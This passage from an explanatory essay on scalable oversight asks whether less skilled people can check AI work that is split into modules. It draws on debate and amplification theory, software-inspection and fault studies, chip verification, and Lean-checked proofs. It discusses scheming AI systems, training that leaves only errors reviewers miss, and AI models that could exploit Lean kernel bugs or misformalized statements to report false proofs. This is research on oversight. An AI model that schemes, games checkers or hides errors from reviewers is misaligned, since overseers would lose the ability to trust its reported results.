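They illustrate the condition with the claim that most studies of a drug support it. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies do. If ten of those 40 were flawed and pointed the other way, the result would be a tie, and the claim would be false. If the ten are chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being overturned, but the claim fails every time. Since 100% is four times 25%, ρ is 4.

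The weakest-link rule does much worse. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 20 subclaims to be true, and exactly one of them, chosen at random, is always wrong. Each subclaim has only a 5% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 20. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, five rounds would take about 1,000 debates with a ρ of 4 and about 3 million with a ρ of 20.

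Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to guarantee that correct arguments win. Without it, Bob can defeat a correct argument that depends on many delicate steps, which is a false alarm. A dishonest Alice still cannot gain, on average, from an unstable argument. In code review, for example, Bob may be unable to find a bug but can say where one is likely. Alice then has to supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if Bob doubts each individual test.

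The theorem, however, concerns average results over many questions, and it assumes that the person's final judgements are right. It proves that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing that strategy needs the true answers, and nobody could run it in practice. The bound on Bob's computing also includes a factor of 8^q, where q is the number of subclaims in one step. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice would have to arrange 60 studies in small groups rather than present them all at once. The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three new co-authors corrected the error in a July 2026 revision.

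### Whether problems split at all

All of these schemes need a person or an AI to find a suitable way to divide the problem. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people cannot do this in general, and points to how badly companies divide intellectual work. Critics also cite an experiment in which programmers solved problems in relay. Wentworth accepts that some problems split well. Assembly lines and competitive markets divide up production, and Wentworth considers mathematics more promising than anything involving the real world. Wentworth does not deny that 100 people can do more in a month than one person. The harder test is whether they still can when each person takes on only a small, simple piece.

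Wentworth is mainly concerned about using such a scheme to solve the whole problem of making advanced AI safe. People would have to split that problem, then split its parts, and so on. A single subproblem that they could not divide without missing some crucial consideration would spoil the result, and this risk grows with the number of subproblems. If there were 200, and people had an independent 99% chance of dividing each one successfully, they would have only about a 13% chance of succeeding with all of them.

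Judgements that cannot be split would be less of a problem if less skilled overseers checked only part of the system's work. For example, if nobody can split the question of which studies the research assistant should include, an expert can judge it whole, and a less skilled overseer can still check the extraction table. The damage is greatest when people split a judgement without realising that they have left something out.

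Wei Dai, another participant in the debate about amplification, questioned the comparison with companies. In economic theory, many failures of organisations arise because their members want different things. For example, employees may claim credit for others' work or hide costs from their managers. Copies of one AI model trained on the same task might have no such conflicts. Christiano and colleagues had made a similar point, adding that copies can work one after another and don't have to be efficient.

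Wentworth replied that sharing information is difficult even among people who want the same thing, and said he had seen coordination problems in startups of about 20 people where there was little internal rivalry. Well-meaning people can also pass on a persuasive but mistaken message, and in a huge tree of subquestions the most persuasive messages would spread furthest. Another participant described a household that spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating rules about infection risk. Its members trusted each other to be honest, but they still saved a great deal of time by replacing the negotiations with a price on risk.

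Dai agreed that such information takes a lot of work to obtain, but thought an almost unlimited supply of AI labour might be able to do that work. Dai was also sceptical of amplification overall, and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence. That objection seems right, because the record of human companies does not establish how copies of a model would perform. But removing conflicts of interest would not remove boundary errors. The extraction and calculation modules in the research assistant have no conflicting interests, and they can still produce a meaningless average from a reversed fatigue scale.

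### The judgements that remain

A more recent critique, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its authors include Irving, who also co-wrote the debate proposal. The paper considers a plan to let AI agents do most of the research on making their successors safe. People would combine the results into an estimate of the chance that the next system is "scheming", or covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

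Some parts of this task still need difficult judgements after it is split. One subtask might be to decide how much an experiment on a specially made model reveals about the next real system. Experts could disagree about that, even though it is much narrower than the original question. The standard versions of amplification and debate assume that one person can judge each subtask correctly.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that no existing method satisfactorily recombines uncertain verdicts that depend on each other. They imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that the next system is not scheming. If the papers were independent, the chance of scheming would look very low. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

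An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. Now suppose that, even after all ten have been read, there is a 10% chance that their shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way and the chance of scheming stays at 50%. The overall chance is then about 5%, roughly 50 times as high. A reviewer could therefore find every paper sound on its own terms and still get the overall estimate badly wrong.

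Prover-estimator debate can represent such connections to some extent, because Bob, the estimator, states joint probabilities for the subclaims in each step. For ten papers, that means a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Someone would still have to know that the papers shared an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two appear related.

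Training a system for reviewers' approval can also lower their detection rate, because it tends to remove the errors they catch and leave the ones they miss. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors, and reviewers catch 90% of one half and 10% of the other, or 50% overall. If training removes errors in the same proportions, it leaves 50 of the easily noticed errors and 450 of the others. The system then makes half as many errors, but reviewers catch only 18% of them. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents may make mistakes unlike those of people, which reviewers have little practice in spotting, and may produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

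They concede that splitting a task is still useful if people can judge each subtask more accurately than the whole, and regard how often that holds in alignment research as an open question. Researchers can investigate this with tasks that experts can judge easily but other people cannot, using the experts' answers to check whether a given way of splitting the work helps non-experts judge it correctly. Bowkis and colleagues recommend including tasks whose parts depend on each other in complicated ways, and having one team plant errors for another to find.

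## Studies of modular software and hardware

Long before AI models could write code, software researchers planted errors in programs for other people to find. They have also timed programmers working on modular and undivided programs, and traced faults in large systems to their causes. Nearly everyone they studied was a programmer or computing student who could have written similar code, and so was not a less skilled overseer. The studies are still relevant because errors that programmers struggle to find are unlikely to be easy for people who cannot program, and because the fault records provide measurements of the share of errors that cross module boundaries.

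### Understanding and changing modular code

Whether modular code is easier to understand depends on how it is divided. Woodfield, Dunsmore and Shen (1981), in *The Effect of Modularization and Comments on Program Comprehension*, gave 48 experienced programmers one of eight versions of a program and a 20-question quiz about it. The versions covered four structures, each with and without comments. One structure was undivided, another had a module for each function, and a third used abstract data types, which are modules that each handle one kind of data that the rest of the program can use only through fixed operations.

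Woodfield and colleagues report that programmers given code organized into abstract data types did significantly better on a comprehension quiz than those given any other structure. This fits Parnas's advice to build modules around hidden design decisions rather than processing steps. However, the quiz did not require anyone to find an error.

Evidence that modular code is quicker to change is mixed. Korson and Vaishnavi asked seven professionals and nine students to modify programs of about 900 lines, some modular and some undivided. According to *Modular vs. monolithic programs* (2019), a reanalysis on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, program structure affected completion times about twice as much as differences between participants did, or 1.5 times as much when two very slow participants were excluded. But Daly and colleagues repeated one of Korson and Vaishnavi's four experiments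 with students in 1994 and found no significant difference.

Differences in ability do not easily explain the conflict, because Daly's students were slower than Korson's participants on the modular program but faster on the undivided one. The quality of the programs may matter more, since a researcher can write an undivided program neatly or messily. Both experiments measured how long people took to make a requested change, not whether they noticed that something was wrong.

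People also have to learn how to divide a program well, and *Teaching Program Decomposition in CS1* (2024) presents a method and exercises for teaching this to beginners. In *Detecting the Reasons for Program Decomposition in CS1 and Evaluating Their Impact*, Charitsis, Piech and Mitchell (2023) collected 49,000 snapshots of code from 168 students working on a difficult introductory assignment. They looked for when students decided to break up a function, and compared the students' habits with the complexity of their code, the time they needed and their exam results. These measures concern students' work on their own programs, so they don't show how well the same students would find errors in someone else's.

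### Defects that one module does not reveal

Code inspection is closer to an overseer's task. Inspectors read a program and look for defects without running it. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation* (2000), tested inspection on object-oriented code, which programmers organise into classes. Each class combines data with short procedures, called methods, that act on it. The inspectors were 47 third-year computing students with at least two years' programming experience but no experience of inspecting code.

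Some defects occurred naturally and the researchers planted others. They call a defect delocalised if the information needed to recognise it is spread through the software. For example, one method that checks whether an email address belongs to a registered user is only a few lines long, but to review it properly, a reader has to know what three methods defined elsewhere do.

Averaged over the 20 defects in the experiment, students found delocalised defects 51% of the time and other defects 76% of the time. Of the eight defects that half of the students or fewer found, six were delocalised, including two that nobody found. The gap is much smaller than the one assumed earlier for the invented novice (70% versus 5%), but these students knew the programming language and could look at the other classes, whereas an overseer who sees only one module cannot look at the others.

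A second experiment, with 64 students, tested a remedy. One group read the code however they liked. The other started with the classes and methods that depended least on the rest, and wrote a short specification of what each method did. When a method used one they had already read, they could consult its specification instead of rereading its code. This resembles assume-guarantee reasoning, except that the specifications were informal and the students wrote them. Students in the two groups found about the same number of defects on average, although the procedure took longer. Together, the students who followed the procedure found every defect, while the other group missed some entirely.

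In a third experiment, 69 students each used one of three techniques to inspect code with 14 defects, eight of them delocalised. One group answered a checklist of questions, such as whether every returned value was correct and of the right type. A second group wrote specifications, as before. The third group traced realistic uses of the system, such as cancelling a flight booking, from class to class.

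| Technique | Defects found, out of 14 | False alarms | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.3 | 3.4 | 72 |
| Writing specifications | 6.2 | 3.2 | 77 |
| Tracing uses | 5.7 | 2.9 | 82 |

These are averages per student. Students who used the checklist did best, but the differences between techniques were significant only at the 10% level. Even with the checklist, the average student missed nearly half the defects, and in each group about a third of what students flagged was not a defect. Omissions were particularly hard to find, which suggests that anyone checking the research assistant's search module for missing studies would also have difficulty.

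The checklist is still the most encouraging part of this work for less skilled overseers, because it lets experienced people decide in advance what a reader should look for. The researchers could draw on two earlier experiments when they wrote its questions. All three experiments used only object-oriented code, and none compared it with an undivided program or varied the inspectors' skill. They identify errors that are hard to see in modular code, but they don't show whether modularity helped or hurt overall. The code was also written by people, and AI-written code may contain different mistakes.

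### How many faults cross a boundary

Fault records from real projects help estimate f, the boundary share in the detection formula. Three studies from the 1980s and early 1990s counted interface faults, which they defined as faults "associated with structures existing outside the module's local environment but which the module used". For example, a module might misread a table that another module maintains.

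Basili and Perricone (1982), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, examined a program for planning satellite missions. Perry and Evangelist (1987), in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*, studied a large real-time system, which must respond to events within strict time limits. Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, surveyed the developers who had dealt with faults in one release of an AT&T system with more than a million lines of code, and compared their result with those of the other two studies.

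| Study | Share of interface faults |
|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 39% |
| Perry and Stieg | 49% |
| Perry and Evangelist | 68% |

With the invented novice's detection rates, these shares would give overall rates of about 45%, 38% and 26%.

The shares depend heavily on how researchers sort the faults, even under a common definition. Perry and Stieg gave developers a list of 22 fault types and then counted 16 of them as interface faults. Those 16 include mistakes in error handling, resource allocation and the design or use of data structures, which could easily lie within one module. Counting these as non-interface faults would reduce the interface share from 49% to about 41%. The 49% covers only faults in design and coding. Errors in the requirements were a separate category, and adding them to the interface faults would raise the share to about 56%.

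An interface fault also differs from a boundary error. If a module passes two values in the wrong order but its specification gives the right order, someone checking that module alone can see the mistake. When a module exactly follows a mistaken specification, the result is a boundary error but not necessarily an interface fault. Basili and Perricone attributed 48% of the errors in the satellite program to requirements or specifications that were wrong or misunderstood. A wrong specification would be a boundary error, and misunderstanding a correct one would usually be a local error, but the published figure combines them.

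Many of those errors occurred in modules that the programmers had taken from earlier projects and modified. Basili and Perricone think the old specifications were not precise enough for the modules' new use. Developers in Drexler's proposal would also reuse components that have worked well, and a component's record in one setting may depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down.

AT&T recorded faults only from the testing phase onwards, after three to fifteen colleagues had reviewed each design, three to five had reviewed the code, and developers had tested the small units. These checks probably removed a smaller share of interface faults than of other faults, so the 49% better describes the faults that remain after module checks than all the errors that programmers make.

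#### Easy to repair, hard to notice

In the satellite program, programmers could correct 89% of errors by changing a single module. Basili and Perricone call this a good argument for the program's modularity. It makes repair easier, but finding an error may require information from several places even when fixing it requires a change in only one. The reversed fatigue scale, for example, needs correcting only in the extraction module.

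In the AT&T survey, interface faults took about as much effort to find as other faults and more effort to fix. This is limited evidence that crossing a boundary does not make an error harder to detect, because "finding" a fault meant reproducing a failure and locating its cause. Professional developers did this work, usually after a test had already gone wrong, while an overseer reading a plausible report has no failed test to start from.

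The developers Perry and Stieg surveyed blamed 18% of the design and coding faults on a lack of knowledge, meaning they hadn't realized there was something they needed to know. An interface specification can supply such knowledge if its writer thinks to include it. Of the faults that developers thought a formal interface specification would best prevent, 74% were interface faults. Across all faults, though, they recommended formal interface specifications less often than talking through how the parts of the application interact, or consulting an expert or clear documentation.

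False alarms were common even in this organisation. About 16% of all problem reports described no fault and came from misunderstandings about interfaces, functions and similar matters. The 16% is a share of reports, not a false alarm rate, because nobody counted how many correct parts the testers accepted.

#### Smaller modules and error rates

Smaller modules do not necessarily contain fewer errors for their size. In the satellite program, 19% of the modules with up to 50 executable lines contained an error, compared with 54% of those with 151 to 200 lines. But the longer modules also had far more code that could contain errors. Basili and Perricone found about 16 errors per thousand executable lines in the smallest modules and fewer than 8 in those with 151 to 200 lines.

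One possible reason is that even a tiny module has interfaces that programmers can get wrong, and splitting a program into more modules creates more interfaces. Another possible reason is that the larger modules still contained undetected errors. The comparison also included few large modules, as only 16 of the 370 had more than 150 executable lines.

A module's content may matter more than its length. *Criteria for software modularization* compares size with "strength", the degree to which a module's parts serve a single purpose, in 453 Fortran modules written by professional programmers. Strength was a good criterion for reducing the fault rate, while arbitrary limits on size made programmers less productive.

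### Verifying chips block by block

Chip designers have a stronger incentive than most programmers to find errors early. If they discover a serious flaw after manufacture, they may have to correct the design and produce the chip again, which is called a "respin". They divide a chip into blocks, such as a processor core and a memory controller, and verify each block against its specification before connecting it to the others.

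Verification engineers usually build a test environment for each block that generates many inputs and compares the block's outputs with those of a reference model, a separate program that the engineers write from the same specification. They also write rules for the interfaces, for example that a block must keep a request active until another block acknowledges it, and they track which situations the tests have covered. After connecting the blocks, they test the whole design in simulation or on special hardware that imitates the chip. This can reveal boundary errors, such as two blocks designed with different meanings for a shared signal.

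Even so, most projects miss something. In a 2024 survey by the Wilson Research Group and Siemens, which sells verification tools, only 14% of custom chip projects succeeded with their first silicon, down from 24% in 2022. Functional flaws, in which the logic does the wrong thing, were the leading cause of respins. Their causes include changed, incorrect or incomplete specifications, as well as mistakes in implementing them.

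Engineers can catch nearly all errors and still have a success rate of only 14%. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 serious flaws and the team has an independent 99.8% chance of catching each one. The team would catch all of them only about 14% of the time. The survey counts projects, not flaws, so it can't provide a detection rate. It does show that a complete design often still has flaws after extensive checks of its blocks and their interfaces.

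Verifying a modular chip design takes many specialists. Chip projects employ roughly as many verification engineers as designers, and the designers spend about half their time on verification. A less skilled person could read the list of passed and failed tests, but the list is useful only if specialists have written sound reference models and interface rules. Modular chip design is therefore not an example of checking without expertise.

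### Comparing independently written versions

An overseer needs less knowledge to compare several versions of the same module, because even someone who doesn't understand the problem can see when two versions give different answers. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification, and the system runs all of them and accepts the majority answer.

The method works best if the versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on about three inputs in a million, so a majority vote fails about 1/300 as often as one version.

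Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran each version on a million generated inputs. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of these inputs, far more than independence would predict given each version's reliability.

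*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) then examined why the failures coincided. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, apparently because parts of the problem were difficult for everyone. In other cases, different mistakes made the programs fail on the same inputs. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes in how the teams worked would probably not reduce these shared failures much.

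Supporters of N-version programming criticised the original experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only whether versions fail independently. Several versions can still be more reliable than one, but multiplying their failure rates does not show by how much.

Measuring the improvement directly is also impractical when a system must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. A billion hours of testing would take one computer more than 100,000 years.

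N-version programming has become popular again because AI models make extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. But AI judges from different companies make correlated errors, which suggests that versions written by different models may also share mistakes. All versions also start from the same specification. If it omits the direction of the fatigue scale, the versions may agree on a meaningless average, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

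### Containing damage without detecting errors

Boundaries between modules can also limit the harm from an unnoticed error. Operating systems are the clearest example. In Linux, device drivers, file systems and network code run in the kernel, the core program with full control of the machine, so a flaw in any of them can give an attacker that control. A microkernel keeps only a few basic functions in the core and runs the other services as separate programs with limited permissions.

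In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) examined Linux vulnerabilities classed as critical and judged what each could have done in a system built on a microkernel. They concluded that 96% would no longer have been critical, and that a formally verified microkernel would have eliminated 40% completely. These are judgements about a hypothetical design, and Heiser has a stake in the result because he is a leader of the work on one such microkernel, seL4. Still, the mechanism is straightforward, because a faulty driver cannot change memory it has no permission to reach.

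Such containment does not raise the detection rate. Moving a flawed driver out of the kernel makes the flaw less dangerous, but a reviewer who reads the driver is no more likely to notice it. Isolation can expose some errors by accident, for example when a module tries to open a forbidden file and triggers an alert that even a lay overseer can understand. It can also hide errors if the system keeps restarting a failed component and nobody asks why it fails.

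For a less skilled overseer, containment may still reduce harm more than a modest improvement in detection would. Suppose an overseer misses half of all errors, and isolation reduces the harm from each missed error by 90%. Total harm then falls as much as it would if the overseer caught 95% of errors. The overseer doesn't have to judge the module's work to get this benefit, but someone with expertise must set the permissions correctly.

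The calculation applies only to harm that the boundary blocks. If the research assistant's search module has no access to the user's email, a fault in that module cannot leak the user's messages. But a reversed fatigue scale causes harm through the extraction table and the final advice, which the system must pass along to be useful.

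## Machine-checked proofs, where only the statement needs a human reader

Mathematics has the strictest interface of this kind. A proof can have millions of steps, but if a reliable program checks them all, a person has to read only the statement being proved.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians (Taylor, *Lean for the working mathematician*, 2026). It dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

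A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, Lean expands both sides using the definitions of the numbers and of addition. Both sides become the fourth number after 0, so they are equal. Longer proofs also use theorems that Lean has already checked. People or AI models can find the steps by any method, because a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed logical rules.

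Machine-checked proofs are a fully formal kind of assume-guarantee reasoning. A later proof can use a theorem only as its formal statement allows, so it cannot rely on an unstated assumption, such as that higher scores on a fatigue scale mean more fatigue.

A proof can also depend on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean lists the axioms behind any theorem, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones. The list is worth checking because an author could add the desired conclusion as an axiom. Apart from that, readers have to trust the kernel and understand the statement, including the definitions it uses.

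Trusting the kernel became harder in 2026. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), people had found very few serious bugs in it over many years, but AI models turned out to be very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead of actually proving the statement. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen a model try this unless someone had asked it to.

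Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several checkers by different programmers, in the hope that they do not share a bug. But Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, so the developers also wanted a checker that was itself proven sound. Lean's creator describes this checker, con-leche, in de Moura (2026), *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Under Breitner's close supervision, the AI model Claude wrote con-leche and a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still introduce errors, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version, con-ron, in another programming language.

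### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

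Two of the files contain the whole claim, as *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows, and the other 175,185 support it. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, Lean's users and developers certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The statement is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it.
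2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron. They worked on an export containing only data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

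Only the first of these takes mathematical expertise. Mathlib's statement, which fits on one line, is that if the Riemann zeta function is zero at a complex number s, where s is not 1 and not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. To judge it, a reader has to know what the zeta function is, that its "trivial" zeros are −2, −4, −6 and so on, that natural numbers in Lean start at 0, and that Lean gives the function a value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined.

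A lay reader cannot judge that line and has to rely on experts. But the experts had little to check, and they could check it before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already presented a formal statement of the hypothesis, so nobody could have tailored it to Alpöge's argument.

The other checks mainly take computing power. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the commands for repeating them on a machine with about 100 gigabytes of memory. One independent checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports similar checks, links to the scripts, and explains why the formal statements mean what they should. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's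 coding tool, but the results came from the checking programs, which anyone can run without Claude.

Human reviewers could not reliably check a proof this large under the weakest-link rule. If they wrongly rejected one correct file in 100,000, independently, an entirely correct proof would pass only about 17% of the time. Kernels rarely reject correct files. One of Sutherland's checkers stopped on five of the 175,187 files because they exceeded its default limit on computing steps, and it accepted all five when Sutherland raised the limit.

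On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. They had rewritten everything behind the interface but kept the theorem statements identical, so nobody had to vet the statements again. Six kernels accepted the new version in a run that took Rubinstein five hours.

None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long by 22 November and still rested on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. Another guide, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components. For this guide, the kernel checked the later deductions separately, with the hardest estimate as an explicit assumption, so a mathematician can study those deductions without first mastering the estimate. An overseer who only wants to know whether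 the proof contains an error needs neither guide.

### Errors in proofs written as prose

Most proofs are still prose, and their readers have to find the errors themselves. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

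OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step, but the mathematician Kevin Buzzard points out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that none of the three came with Lean code.

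But the withdrawals do not show how much safer the papers with code are. All three stem from a single error, and since about 55% of the papers had no code, that error was more likely than not to occur in one of them by chance. One day was also too short to find every mistake in 722 papers.

AI models can find errors in prose proofs too. On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, and readers using AI models reported problems within hours, according to Torres. But if such readers find no errors, they cannot be sure they looked hard enough, whereas a kernel accepts a proof only after checking every step.

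### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The remaining weak point is the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The claim that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy a³ + b³ = c³ is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the claim as a well-formed statement, but its kernel would reject any attempt to prove it.

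The kernel would, however, also accept a proof of the opposite, that some natural numbers a, b and c and some n ≥ 3 satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Suppose someone asks an AI model to prove or disprove Fermat's Last Theorem and supplies Buzzard's version as the formal statement. The model could set a, b and c to 0 and n to 3, and truthfully report that Lean had checked its disproof. Every other kernel would accept it too, because each step is valid. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes this boundary error, but the person reading the statement has to notice that it allows zero.

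Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built six deceptive Lean files to see which checks would catch them. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one that 1 is prime. Looking at the axioms exposes two, and rerunning the kernel exposes a third. The other three pass every automated check, and only someone who reads the statement and its definitions will notice them. Because Sonny constructed these examples, they show that such deception is possible but not how often it happens.

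Reading the definitions can be a large job. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, according to Xena. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it.

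That evidence covers only one kind of error. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the statement would claim too much and be false, so a proof should be impossible. A failed proof could therefore expose the error. But if the definition let in extra groups, the statement would claim too little. It would still be true that every finite simple group is on the list, so the proof could go through, and catching the error would take a careful reader.

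Such mismatches also occur in published work. Buzzard found that about 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspected that some of the Lean versions were unfinished. Still, someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

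The 13% figure covers missing theorems, not wrongly translated ones. Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining papers to fail, but wrote in November that nobody had yet tested them all systematically. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

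### Goals that can be written formally

The same method can work for AI-written software if someone can state formally what the software must do. For example, to trust that con-leche never accepts a contradiction, a user needs to understand the theorem about it and trust both the compiler and the kernel that checked the proof, but does not have to read Claude's code.

Even this theorem rules out only one kind of wrong acceptance. It does not rule out the rejection of valid proofs, because a checker that rejected every proof would also never accept a contradiction. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean in November could not process the Riemann proof because they did not support one construction in it, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche.

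Ordinary applications are harder to specify. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging website written entirely in Lean. The goal was to pass RealWorld's official tests, which send requests to the site and click through its pages in a browser. The developer proved a few properties and concluded that such a site can only "partly" be made correct by construction. The tests cover only particular cases, and nobody had a complete statement of how a good blogging site behaves.

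In the research assistant, the calculation module suits this method best. A statistician could write the formula for pooling results, and a proof could show that the code computes it correctly for every possible table. For the extraction module, a program can check that a copied number appears in the study, but someone has to read the study to know whether the number belongs to the treated group. The search module would need a formal definition of a relevant study, and the writing module would need a formal definition of good advice for a particular person. Bowkis and colleagues give an example that is even harder to define formally, which is judging how much an experiment on a specially made model reveals about the next system.

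Formal proof also cannot establish that its symbols match the world. For example, a proof may assume that a study used a particular fatigue scale, but confirming this requires checking the study's questionnaire.

An AI model can help write a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that statement. Taylor provides instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results in Lean. Those mathematicians know what their theorems should say, so they are well placed to notice a bad translation. A patient who asked a model to formalise "iron supplements will help me" would find it much harder to tell whether the formal statement left something out.

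## Experiments in which each person saw only one piece

Most work has no formal statement that a computer could check, so someone has to judge the pieces. Between 2018 and 2021, Ought and OpenAI ran experiments in which people did or judged work while seeing only a small part of it.

Researchers isolated the participants for two reasons. First, someone with only ten minutes or a few hundred characters of text cannot grasp a long problem as a whole, and in that respect resembles a less skilled overseer. Second, if participants could see everything, one able participant might solve the whole problem, and the experiment would measure that person's ability instead of the value of splitting the problem.

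The AI models of the time were too weak to take part in most of these experiments. Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that researchers should have people play the AI systems' roles rather than wait for better models. They expected some human weaknesses to appear only in realistic settings, such as discussions of questions that involve values, which models could not yet handle.

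The participants were imperfect stand-ins for less skilled overseers because they lacked time and context but not skill. A programmer with ten minutes still knows how to program. A real overseer might have less skill and much more time, so neither good nor bad results carry over directly.

### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers solve problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and a working program. One simple problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to read the problem, make notes in a shared document and write code in a shared editor. A new player then took over, and the relay ended when someone computed the correct answer.

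The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. They averaged 72 minutes per problem, within the 20 to 90 minutes that Ought estimated one player working alone would need. Many relays stopped early. When Ought (2018) published nearly final totals, 15 of the 40 problems had received fewer than five turns, or at most 40 minutes of work. On another unsolved problem, the players' answer was wrong by only 0.00000001.

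The longest chain had 41 players. Their program used a row of true-or-false values to keep track of the digits in a number, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as false. The mistake remained when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the chain's failure. Together the players had spent nearly seven hours on the problem, but each had only ten minutes to read the notes, understand the program and look for faults. The error was confined to a single line, but nobody could recognise it without knowing what that line was supposed to do.

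Some players found ways to make the pieces self-contained. One recalled making the most progress when the notes listed a clear next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On other problems, the same player found ten pages of notes and spent the whole turn reading. Ought also thought it helped when players wrote tests for parts of a solution, which let later players check code written by strangers.

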